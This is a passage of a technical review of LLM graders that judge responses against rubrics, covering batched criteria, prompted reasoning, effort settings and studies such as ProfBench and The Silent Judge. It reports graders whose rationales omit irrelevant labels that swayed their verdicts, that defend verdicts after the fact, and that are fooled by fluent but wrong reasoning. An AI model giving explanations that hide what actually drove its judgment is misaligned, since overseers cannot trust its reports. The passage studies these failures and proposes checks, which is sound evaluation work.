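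*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used human labels to test three newer, fast models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model graded the same responses one criterion at a time and with the whole list of criteria at once. Using the whole list caused almost no loss of accuracy on two datasets. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.2 points on student answers to chemistry questions, and rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on replies from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Results were mixed on seven other datasets, most of which used graded levels. Two graders gained about 6 points on learners' essays, while one lost 5 points on long answers and another lost 4.5 on chatbot replies.

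Two features of this test may explain the difference from *RubricEval*. All three graders reason by default, and none ran without reasoning. The lists of criteria were also short, averaging about seven for the chemistry answers and two for HealthBench. The result may not hold for much longer rubrics, such as the banking ones of Dücker and colleagues.

Grading a whole list of criteria in one request cut the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021, but reduced the cost by only 19 to 45%. The grader still has to reason about every criterion and write a verdict on it, and that output accounts for most of the cost.

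Even when accuracy stays the same, individual verdicts can change. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a grader's verdict on each criterion alone with its verdict on the same criterion in a list of up to ten. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time, but all its verdicts matched on only 36% of responses. The 36% is close to what the 88.7% would imply for ten criteria, since 0.887 to the tenth power is 0.30. Random variation can't explain the changes, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. Simply reordering the list could reverse a verdict. These changes occurred even though the graders wrote an analysis of each criterion before giving its verdict. The study checked verdicts against those of another model, GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts an expert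 would accept.

Grading a whole list of criteria at once seems riskier when responses are long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested graders on 2,458 human-labelled criteria for research reports and records of coding agents' work. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens. Putting several criteria in one call saved effort but made the verdicts less accurate, and weaker graders were more sensitive to the prompt's wording.

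*Autorubric*, the grading software that Rao and Callison-Burch also wrote, grades one criterion per call by default, which is a sensible starting point. If the rubric is short and the grader reasons anyway, testing a sample both this way and with all the criteria in one call is worthwhile, because the single call may be just as accurate and noticeably cheaper.

### Where written reasoning did not help

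The official HealthBench grading prompt tells the grader to write an explanation before its verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), it had the lowest macro-F1 of the prompts tested on that benchmark, 0.619. This was 0.062 lower than the study's own prompt with the original rubric (95% interval 0.035 to 0.088). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. It also compares whole prompts, so something other than the explanation may have caused the lower score.

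For proofs in a university course, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared o3-mini's marks on rubric items under several prompts with the teaching assistants' own marks. On the short-answer problems, of which there were only two, a prompt with the instructor's solution did best most often, ahead of one that asked the model to explain its reasoning. o3-mini already reasons before it answers, so an instruction to reason may have added little.

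Evidence from pairwise preference judging is more favourable. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* that turning on thinking mode in small Qwen3 models raised accuracy by about 10 points. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most graders became less consistent when they had to omit their explanations.

A different technique, adding model-written evaluation steps to the prompt, has a poor record. G-Eval, a popular method from 2023, had a model write these steps from the rating instructions. When Chiang and Lee tested this with ChatGPT, the steps improved agreement with people on three qualities of summaries but reduced it on fluency. On chatbot replies, the steps made no significant difference to three qualities out of four and worsened judgments of whether a reply used the facts it was given. *Calibrating LLM-Based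 Evaluator* (2023) added such steps to already refined criteria, and the average correlation with human ratings was 0.523 with or without them.

Both studies give much the same explanation: the steps mostly repeated the criteria in other words. "Check whether the summary is coherent" gives the grader no new information about coherence. This suggests that an instruction to reason should name the work that the criterion requires. For A, it might be "Calculate the net present value yourself, showing each discounted payment. Then quote the response's final figure, compare the two and give your verdict." For C, it might have the grader list every technical term in the paragraph and note whether the response explains it. Neither wording has been tested.

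It is easy to check whether an instruction to reason first works by running three prompts on the same criteria, using a sample with expert verdicts: verdict only, verdict then reason, and reason then verdict. If the second does as well as the third, the improvement comes from asking for an explanation and not from the reasoning. The model must be one that doesn't think beforehand or has its thinking switched off, because a hidden chain of thought would precede the verdict in all three. If the grader writes its output as a data record, one should check the order of the fields in the raw text, since software may rearrange them afterward.

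### Reasoning hides the grader's uncertainty

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. The grade can be the most likely score or the average of the whole distribution. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that reasoning makes this distribution narrower. GPT-4o gave scores from 1 to 9, which were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, a test of picking the preferred response from two, the standard deviation averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

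The formula for a grader that reasons first shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of the analyses a grader might write about criterion C would conclude that the paragraph is clear, and 40% that it isn't. The grader writes only one of them. If it argues that the paragraph is clear, it may then give "met" a probability of 99%. That figure mostly reflects the analysis the grader happened to write, so it no longer shows that the case was close.

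Having the grader reason first can reduce accuracy when the average score matters. Wang and colleagues scored the two responses in each pair separately and counted the higher-scoring one as the winner, so this evidence is also pairwise. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Grader | Score used | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most likely | 69.6 | 72.2 |
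| Llama 3.1 8B | Average | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | Average | 87.4 | 88.0 |

Across four models and two ways of scoring, graders that used the average score did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. For GPT-4o the differences were small, and reasoning helped when the grader used only the most likely score.

Much of the benefit of a wide distribution here comes from breaking ties. Two responses that both get a 7 may have averages of 6.8 and 7.2. A met-or-unmet verdict on one response has no tie to break, so the result is no reason to stop graders from reasoning about criterion A. It matters more if the probabilities are used directly, for example as partial credit in a training reward or to choose which verdicts a person should review.

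For those purposes, the probability a grader gives after reasoning is likely a poor guide. Running the grader several times and counting the verdicts should recover some of the lost information. In the example, about six runs in ten would end in "met", which would flag the criterion for an expert to check.

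## When reasoning defends a verdict instead of testing it

Written analysis improves a verdict only if the grader uses it to check the response. A grader may instead lean towards a verdict for some other reason, such as the response's confident tone, and then write an analysis that defends it. This rationalization is hard to spot because the analysis can read as well as a real check and because wrong verdicts often have other causes.

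### Honest errors, different readings and rationalization

Suppose a grader accepts the response of $343 under criterion A, "calculates the net present value correctly". Its rationale might take any of these invented forms:

- An honest error: "The payments are worth 454.55, 413.22 and 475.66 today, or 1,343.43 in all. Subtracting the cost leaves 343.43, which matches the response. Met."
- A looser reading: "The response discounts each payment and subtracts the cost. It makes a slip in the addition, but the criterion is about using the right method. Met."
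- A likely rationalization: "The response sets out its calculation clearly, uses the correct discount rate and reaches a well-supported figure. Met."

In the honest error, the grader did test the response, and correcting the last payment to 375.66 would reverse the verdict. In the looser reading, the grader's reasoning shows what it lets pass, so rewording the criterion should fix the problem. The rationalization would fit an answer of $243 or $443 equally well, because it doesn't depend on the figure.

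Readings can also be too strict. Under criterion C, "explains the main risk clearly to a non-specialist", a grader might write: "The paragraph uses 'cash flow' without defining it. Unmet." Experts might disagree, but they can see what they are disagreeing about. If the grader had written only "not clear enough", they could not see how it had read the criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for a firm verdict that depends on an undeclared premise. Its evidence comes from choices between two options using a whole rubric, but the problem applies to vague single criteria too.

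A rationale alone can't show whether the grader tested its verdict or only defended it. The grader that praised the "well-supported figure" might have checked the sum internally and described its work badly. Saying that a grader rationalized is a claim about what caused its verdict, so testing that claim means changing a possible cause and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Influences that graders don't mention

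Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with false labels. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In one test, they labelled one text in each pair as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini's figure fell from 58% to 42%. Labels naming an expert, a human or a language model as the author also shifted choices, mostly by less. Both graders' rationales cited clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

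The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so these rationales couldn't have affected the verdicts. The experiment shows that a reason written afterwards can leave out something that affected the verdict, but it doesn't show that a grader that reasons first would do the same. For a factual question, a date of 1950 is arguably relevant, since the answer may be out of date. That reasoning doesn't apply to short stories, where the date labels still moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points.

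The follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used the same order of output with six graders and six kinds of label. On average, graders mentioned the labels in 10% of rationales for factual answers and 2% of those for stories. Some results show why counting mentions is a poor test of influence:

| Grader | Label | Texts | Shift in choices (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
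|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on a label that it never mentioned. Gemma often mentioned a label that made no difference to its choices. Counting mentions automatically also introduces errors. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which studied question answering rather than grading, used language models to detect whether written reasoning credited a planted hint. These detectors agreed with human annotators 80 to 87% of the time. Only 36% of the cases flagged by the less accurate detector actually credited the hint.

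Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent rationalization by making graders collect evidence first. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the two summaries had the same content in different words, so neither deserved to win. The graders first saw false labels for which summary a language model had written, and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. When they had to write notes quoting the texts, and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5 to 22%. They changed 76 to 82% when told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency without quoting anything.

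The size of that effect is doubtful. The false labels had hardly moved verdicts towards the favoured summary under the ordinary prompt, so many of the later changes may have occurred because the graders tended to switch answers when given new information. Tapwal and colleagues also reported no confidence intervals. But quoting evidence first did well in another of their tests, which padded one summary with redundant text. The padding moved verdicts towards that summary by 4 to 11 points with the ordinary prompt, 9 to 14 points with the four named qualities, and 0 to 2 points with quoted notes. The list of qualities to discuss apparently gave the graders more ways to praise the padding.

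All these experiments compared two texts. How often an irrelevant label changes a met-or-unmet verdict on a single criterion remains untested.

### Does the verdict follow the reasoning?

When a grader reasons first, its verdict seems to follow from its reasoning. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the probabilities of the verdict words couldn't show whether a grader had considered a different verdict, because the verdict repeated a commitment the grader had already made in its reasoning. That reasoning could still be rationalization, because an "expert" label could have biased it from the first sentence.

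A more direct test would be to cut the reasoning short, replace it with the reasoning for another response, or edit one of its steps, and then have the grader write its verdict. There seem to be no published results from such tests on graders. For models doing other tasks, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links how much written reasoning affects the answer to how difficult the task is. If graders behave similarly, editing the reasoning should affect the verdict more for A, which requires a calculation, than for B, which only requires finding a figure.

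A rationale that fits its verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve graders compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, giving a separate verdict on each of five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. When a verdict was wrong, the rationale supported that same verdict in 87% of cases and the correct one in only 2%. This doesn't show that the graders were defending their verdicts, because a rationale that led to a wrong verdict would also support it. Asking for a rationale before each verdict didn't reliably improve agreement with people. When graders had to give rationales, judging each criterion in a separate call lowered macro-F1 for all twelve, unlike in *RubricEval*. One possible reason is that people saw no difference between the responses in 95% of safety judgments and 72% of truthfulness judgments,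 and a grader that has to write about one criterion at a time may report a difference where people saw none.

A grader can also reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons graders gave for preferring one response with those given by human experts. o3 and o3-mini picked the right response about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one example, a user asked for advertisements with a "count limit" of 100. Both graders correctly preferred the response that kept to 100 characters. o3 noted that the other response broke the limit. o3-mini instead gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" without checking the advertisements' length, so it would presumably have accepted the same heading above longer ones.

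Even the best graders matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Each grader could list only five reasons, so one that left out an expert's reason may have had other good ones and wasn't necessarily rationalizing. A false reason is stronger evidence of rationalization. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a grader that picked the right response but justified its choice mainly by presentation and endorsed the central calculation in the wrong response. Such a verdict counts as correct in accuracy figures, although the grader missed the error that should have decided it.

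### When the response argues for itself

A response can also give the grader reasons to accept it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured how persuasive the reasoning supplied with an answer can be. The graders wrote no reasoning of their own and replied only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

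The graders saw answers to 500 factual questions, first alone and then with the answering model's written reasoning. They had no reference answers. The table shows the percentage of answers they accepted and the percentage of their verdicts that were right.

| Answers from | Grader | Accepted, without → with reasoning | Right verdicts, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23% correct) | Qwen3-8B | 58 → 88 | 58 → 33 |
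| | GPT-4o | 44 → 41 | 74 → 74 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 → 19 | 76 → 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46% correct) | Qwen3-8B | 47 → 94 | 76 → 51 |
| | GPT-4o | 53 → 92 | 88 → 52 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 → 70 | 90 → 56 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and graded more accurately when it saw that reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every grader tested. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 87% when it also saw the reasoning.

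Part of the explanation is that a grader that doesn't know the answer can judge little beyond whether a response is coherent, and a wrong response can be coherent. In one case, the question was about the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The answering model placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a coherent account that ended in a wrong name. Catching the mistake takes knowledge of the band, which a weak grader lacks.

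To test whether fluency itself matters, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and Qwen3-8B's, when it was the grader, fell from 91% to 61%. When they came at the end, the rates fell only to 39% and 86%. Evidently the graders treated fluent reasoning as a sign of a correct answer. That is sensible when wrong answers come with clumsy reasoning, but it fails when a strong model argues equally well for right and wrong answers.

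Raw agreement can hide this effect. On easy mathematics problems, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, seeing the reasoning raised the same model's accuracy as a grader from 75% to 95%. But the share of wrong answers the model accepted also rose, from 40% to 87%. Because only 6% of the answers were wrong, accepting more of them barely affected its overall accuracy.

If a criterion concerns only the final figure, as A does, it is therefore safer to show the grader the final answer without the argument for it, and certainly without the answering model's hidden chain of thought. For C, the grader has to judge the explanation, so it has to stay. The grading prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) includes a useful instruction to judge "the actual answer rather than claims of compliance". It also has the grader write its reason first, without a provisional verdict.

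More specific questions can help too. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three graders rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings ranked an explanation with working advice above one without it only 56 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, one grader ranked the better explanation higher about 97% of the time. Such a question makes the grader work out a consequence, so sounding plausible helps an explanation less.

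### Why steadier verdicts can still be wrong

Prompting a grader to reason sometimes makes it more consistent, but it can do so by leading the grader to make the same mistake every time. For example, a grader that rejects the $343 response in six runs out of ten without reasoning might, when prompted to reason, write each time that the method is sound and accept the response in all ten.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured consistency with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a student's exam results by the student's ability and the properties of each question. In their study, the text being rated replaces the student, and four versions of the grading prompt replace the questions. The prompts differed only in trivial ways, such as a typo or an extra line break. The method estimates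 each text's underlying quality. One of its measures shows how much the link between quality and rating varies across the four prompts, and a lower value means the grader is more consistent.

Choi and colleagues had seven graders rate chatbot replies on five criteria. They report that detailed instructions made ratings steadier and that adding prompted reasoning helped further, but their figures support the claim about reasoning for only some graders. Adding reasoning to the detailed instructions made ratings steadier in 12 of the 35 combinations of grader and criterion, less steady in 22, and no different in one. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick became steadier on four of the five criteria, while GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B became less steady on all five. The researchers didn't compare these ratings with human ones, so we can't tell whether the steadier ratings were also more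 accurate.

Another part of the same study did compare graders with people, and the steadier grader wasn't always closer to them. When rating whether summaries were consistent with their sources, GPT-4o passed both of the study's reliability checks and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed one. But the distribution of Gemini's quality estimates was closer to that of human raters, at a distance of 0.26 compared with 0.55 for GPT-4o.

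*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives a simpler example. A language model sorted 3,948 cases of model behaviour into two types, and the proportions hardly changed from the first 500 cases to the last. When people checked a sample, they moved most of the sampled cases of one type to the other.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a few of the strongest graders were as consistent on hard comparisons without written reasoning as with it, or slightly more consistent.

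### How to check a grader

The studies above suggest a set of checks, though nobody has tested them together on single criteria. The checks require a sample of responses with expert verdicts and a grader with its hidden thinking turned off.

The first step is to grade the sample with and without prompted reasoning and count the verdicts that reasoning fixes and breaks for each type of criterion. Suppose there are 200 verdicts on criteria like A and 200 on criteria like C. Reasoning fixes 30 and breaks 6 in the first group, and fixes 8 and breaks 22 in the second. The overall score would rise by 2.5 points, but the score on the C-type criteria would fall by 7 points, so a direct verdict is better for those. Running each set-up twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

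The next step is to split the 22 broken verdicts into wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. If most are acceptances, the grader may be using its reasoning to argue for the response. If most are rejections, it may be looking too hard for faults or reading the criterion too strictly. An arithmetic slip in a rationale suggests an ordinary mistake. An unstated requirement that recurs across rationales suggests the grader is reading the criterion differently than intended, which clearer wording should fix. The main warning sign of rationalization is praise or criticism general enough to fit almost any response.

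For criteria like A, the wrong responses are worth grading again with only the final answer left in. If the grader then rejects more of them, the arguments in those responses had been leading it to accept them.

The grader should also quote the passage that decides each verdict, and a program can check that the quotation appears in the response, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If the quotation is invented, the stated evidence doesn't exist, even if the verdict is right. A quotation that passes this check may still be irrelevant. When a criterion is "unmet" because something is missing from the response, there may be nothing to quote, so the grader should be able to answer "none", and a person should check some of those cases.

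To plant an irrelevant cue, one can grade the same responses with a note attributing them to a finance professor, with a note attributing them to a first-year student, and with no note. Who wrote a response has no bearing on whether $343 is correct. If more verdicts change than between two identical runs, and they change in the direction the note suggests, the cue is influencing the grader. If the rationales then mention only the calculation, they omit part of what decided the verdict. If nothing changes, the grader has passed for this cue only and could still be influenced by length or a confident tone.

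*Autorubric* requires a reason for every verdict, but its documentation describes these reasons as after-the-fact rationalizations that don't replace human review. Treating them this way is a sensible default for any grader that hasn't passed these checks.

Where the software allows it, one can also edit the grader's reasoning. If the grader correctly calculates $243.43 and rejects a response of $343, changing its figure to $343.43 and having it continue from there should change the verdict to "met". If the verdict stays "unmet", either the grader detected the altered sum or the written calculation didn't decide the verdict. Keeping only the altered result, without the steps, helps to distinguish these explanations because there is then no faulty sum to detect.

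## Reasoning models as graders and how much effort to set

Anyone who uses a reasoning model as a grader has to decide how much reasoning to allow. Many of these models offer low, medium and high effort settings, and some also have a minimal setting that almost turns reasoning off.

### One-word verdicts in four professions

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) compare these settings in the most detail, in *ProfBench*. They recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, who wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague. The same experts wrote the rubrics and gave yes-or-no verdicts on responses from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, spending 10 to 20 hours on each task. The grader tests used about 3,500 of the resulting 7,347 verdicts. When two more experts in the same field regraded a sample, agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a kappa for more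 than two raters) of 0.912.

Each grader was given one response and one criterion, and had to answer with only Yes or No. Non-reasoning models produced a single token, while reasoning models could use up to 32,000, nearly all of them for thinking.

ProfBench's graders didn't see the task. This works because the criteria are supposed to contain everything a grader needs. For example, one chemistry criterion gives the expected pH as 9.05, plus or minus 0.05. Criterion A, "calculates the net present value correctly", would be nearly impossible to grade this way, because the grader wouldn't know the true cash flows. ProfBench therefore mostly shows how much thinking helps with criteria like B, where it should help only a little because the criterion already states the result.

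### Separating accuracy from bias

ProfBench's main score is macro-F1 minus a "bias index". To calculate the index, Wang and colleagues take the share of criteria that the grader accepts and subtract the share that the experts accept, separately for each of the three models that wrote responses. The index is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate was higher than the experts' by 5.5 percentage points for o3, 5.0 for Grok 4 and 4.6 for DeepSeek R1. Its index is only 0.9 because it was too lenient by a similar amount with all three.

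This is a reasonable thing to measure, but subtracting it makes thinking look more useful for accuracy than it was. Four models ran with thinking both off and on:

| Grader | Macro-F1, off → on | Bias index, off → on | Headline score, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 → 78.4 | 2.9 → 0.3 | 73.4 → 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.4 → 77.5 | 3.1 → 2.8 | 73.3 → 74.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 75.2 → 77.3 | 2.4 → 0.7 | 72.8 → 76.6 |
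| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.2 → 74.0 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 70.2 → 70.9 |

On average, thinking raised the headline score by 2.7 points and macro-F1 by only 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4's headline score went up even though its verdicts matched the experts' less well. It was already too strict, and thinking made it stricter. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also too strict without thinking, but became slightly lenient with it.

The thinking version of Qwen3-30B did far worse than the version without thinking, with a macro-F1 of 41.5 compared with 75.5. Guessing would score higher than 41.5, so a technical fault seems more likely than bad judgment.

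The effort settings show a similar pattern. The table gives macro-F1 at each setting and the cost of grading the whole test set at low and high effort.

| Grader | Minimal | Low | Medium | High | Cost, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.3 | $11.58 → $30.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.8 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 77.7 | $2.05 → $4.88 |
| GPT-5 nano | 63.2 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 | $0.48 → $2.11 |
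| o3 | n/a | 78.7 | 78.2 | 77.9 | $14.01 → $21.04 |
| o4-mini | n/a | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 | $7.80 → $10.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | n/a | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.4 | $0.50 → $0.88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | n/a | 77.5 | 77.8 | 77.9 | $0.28 → $0.46 |

Going from minimal to low effort helped all three GPT-5 models, especially the smallest, GPT-5 nano. At minimal effort, nano accepted criteria 19 to 27 percentage points less often than the experts did, and at low effort it was no longer too strict. Beyond low effort, the gains were small, and o3 got slightly worse. Most of the differences between low and high effort could be noise, because Wang and colleagues ran each grader once and a one-point difference is only about 35 of 3,500 verdicts, spread over 40 tasks.

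The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 79.2, and the best one-token grader, an early version of Kimi K2, reached 77.6. The experts agreed closely with each other, so most of the graders' remaining errors must have causes that more thinking doesn't fix.

### Does more effort make a grader biased?

Wang and colleagues report that raising reasoning effort above the low setting tends to increase bias, and suggest that longer thinking may strengthen a grader's preference for responses from its own model family. From low to high effort, the bias index rose from 1.8 to 5.0 for GPT-5 nano, from 0.6 to 3.0 for gpt-oss-120b and from 1.9 to 3.5 for gpt-oss-20b. It rose by less than a point for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, and fell for o3.

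However, all three GPT-5 models had their highest bias index, between 5.1 and 8.2, at minimal effort. Some thinking evidently reduced their bias, so bias doesn't rise steadily with thinking.

The increases above low effort may also be partly chance. Each response model accounts for about 1,160 of the verdicts, and a good grader disagrees with the experts on roughly 22% of them, so each of the three biases has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between the largest and smallest bias will average about 2.3 points even for an impartial grader. Most of the values at low, medium and high effort are around that size. Wang and colleagues' check on their final grader is consistent with this. When they shuffled which model had written which response, the grader's real index was well within the range that shuffling produced.

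The explanation based on model families is also hard to test with these data, because every grader run at several effort levels came from OpenAI, as did o3. If graders from other companies also scored o3's responses more leniently as effort rose, self-preference would be the wrong explanation.

### Which criteria gained from thinking

The published results divide criteria into extraction (34% of the total), reasoning (63%) and style (3%). The gains in macro-F1 were largest for style:

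| Change | Extraction | Reasoning | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal → low | 78.9 → 78.1 | 75.2 → 76.6 | 64.8 → 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 79.2 → 80.1 | 74.5 → 76.7 | 67.7 → 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off → on | 77.6 → 77.5 | 73.3 → 72.3 | 64.1 → 66.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low → high | 79.2 → 78.9 | 75.7 → 76.7 | 72.4 → 80.8 |

Thinking helps most with style criteria, most of which are mechanical checks, such as whether one part of an answer stays within 100 words or every stock price is rounded to two decimal places. To apply them, a grader has to count words or find every price, which takes many small steps. These gains are therefore almost no evidence of how much thinking would help with C, "explains the main risk clearly to a non-specialist". The test also included only about 100 style verdicts, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain, although all four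 graders improved.

Extraction criteria, which are closest to B, barely changed. Physics gained the most of any field when gpt-oss-120b went from low to high effort (86.0 to 89.5), while finance fell from 72.1 to 69.7.

Some errors remained even at high effort. One chemistry criterion required a reaction to take place in diethyl ether. The response named diethyl ether as the main solvent for all steps, but not in the passage describing the reaction. The grader checked only that passage and rejected the response. Telling the grader to search the whole response for each part of the criterion might help more here than extra thinking, though nobody has tested this.

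In another case, the experts may have been wrong. According to the criterion, a reactive compound called an ylide forms by substitution. The grader's objection was that substitution makes a salt, and the ylide forms when a base removes a proton from that salt. Wang and colleagues count this as the grader's mistake, but the chemistry in the objection is right. When a criterion is faulty, better reasoning can lower a grader's measured agreement with the experts.

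In ProfBench's trials with GPT-4.1, asking for "1 or 0" instead of "Yes or No" lowered the score by 4.5 points, more than most graders gained from thinking. More elaborate prompts, including some that asked for reasoning, did not raise the score. *RubricEval* found large gains from prompted reasoning, but its criteria tested instruction following, and many probably required more checking than ProfBench's.

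### A cheap grader with two effort settings

Wang and colleagues used these differences to build their official grader, which runs gpt-oss-120b at high effort on physics, chemistry and style criteria and at low effort on everything else. Its macro-F1 was 78.7, compared with 77.3 using only low effort and 78.4 using only high effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 was half a point higher than the official grader's, but both had a headline score of 78.2, and the official grader cost $0.70 compared with $41.46 for Gemini.

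The researchers chose the rule after seeing which setting did better on each group of criteria, then scored it on the same verdicts, so some of its advantage over a single setting is probably luck. The private half of the benchmark would provide a fairer test. The general idea is still sensible, because more effort helped mostly on criteria that require the grader to calculate or count something.

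The grader was also less precise than its low bias suggests. With criteria weighted by importance, its scores for the three response models were within 1.3 points of the experts'. But the grader put o3 ahead of Grok 4 by 3.0 points, compared with the experts' 0.9. Differences of a point or two on such a leaderboard mean very little at any effort setting.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

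In law and finance, a reasoning model and an ordinary one graded about equally well. *PRBench* compared two experts and three models as graders of responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. Average kappa with the experts was 0.603 for the reasoning model o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so neither had much room to show an advantage. The experts had a slightly higher macro-F1, at 0.813 compared with 0.801 and 0.802 for those two models, and all three scores were above those reported for HealthBench. *PRBench* uses o4-mini because it was cheaper.

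*PRBench*'s grading prompt resembles HealthBench's, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, so GPT-4.1 probably also wrote some reasoning. The tie is therefore probably between two ways of reasoning, and it doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

A reasoning model had a clearer advantage in grading medical summaries. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had models rate summaries of patient records on nine qualities, eight of them on a scale from 1 to 5. The best grader was the reasoning model o3-mini with five examples in its prompt. On 40 test summaries, its intraclass correlation with seven physicians was 0.818 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854), where 1 means perfect agreement. Its scores were closer to the physicians' than GPT-4o's were on almost every quality, especially on how well a summary was organized, cited its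 sources and combined information.

In one example, the physicians' median score for combining information was 2. GPT-4o gave a 5 and wrote that the summary showed "excellent synthesis", in terms that would fit almost any summary. o3-mini, a reasoning model, gave a 2 and wrote that the summary grouped separate statements loosely and didn't put the acute problem first for an emergency doctor. Both models explained their scores, so the explanation alone doesn't account for o3-mini's better score here. The models also differ in other ways, and one example can't show which difference mattered. Having several copies of o3-mini discuss the scores lowered the correlation to 0.768, partly because they sometimes converged too quickly on a high score.

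Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* that DeepSeek R1 often graded translations and news summaries worse than DeepSeek V3, the non-reasoning model it is based on. Across four qualities of summaries, R1's average correlation with human ratings was 0.351, compared with 0.399 for V3. R1 also did worse on English–German and Chinese–English translations, but about as well as V3 on Hebrew–English.

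R1 did much better on one of those four qualities, whether a summary is consistent with its source, at 0.565 compared with 0.331. Judging consistency requires checking facts, so this fits the idea that reasoning helps when there is something to check. But that idea doesn't explain why o3-mini got only about 0.24 on the same quality, compared with 0.430 for GPT-4o mini.

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its correlation on English–German translations from 0.471 to 0.577, and on Chinese–English from 0.491 to 0.568. On summaries it made almost no difference (0.335 and 0.337). The translation prompt asked for a list of errors with the severity of each, while the summary prompt asked for ratings of general qualities. More thinking gives a grader more chances to find a specific error, but apparently doesn't help it decide whether a text deserves a 3 or a 4. Both tasks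 produced ratings rather than verdicts on rubric criteria, so the results are only indirect evidence about criterion-by-criterion grading.

### Ten newer models with the correct answer supplied

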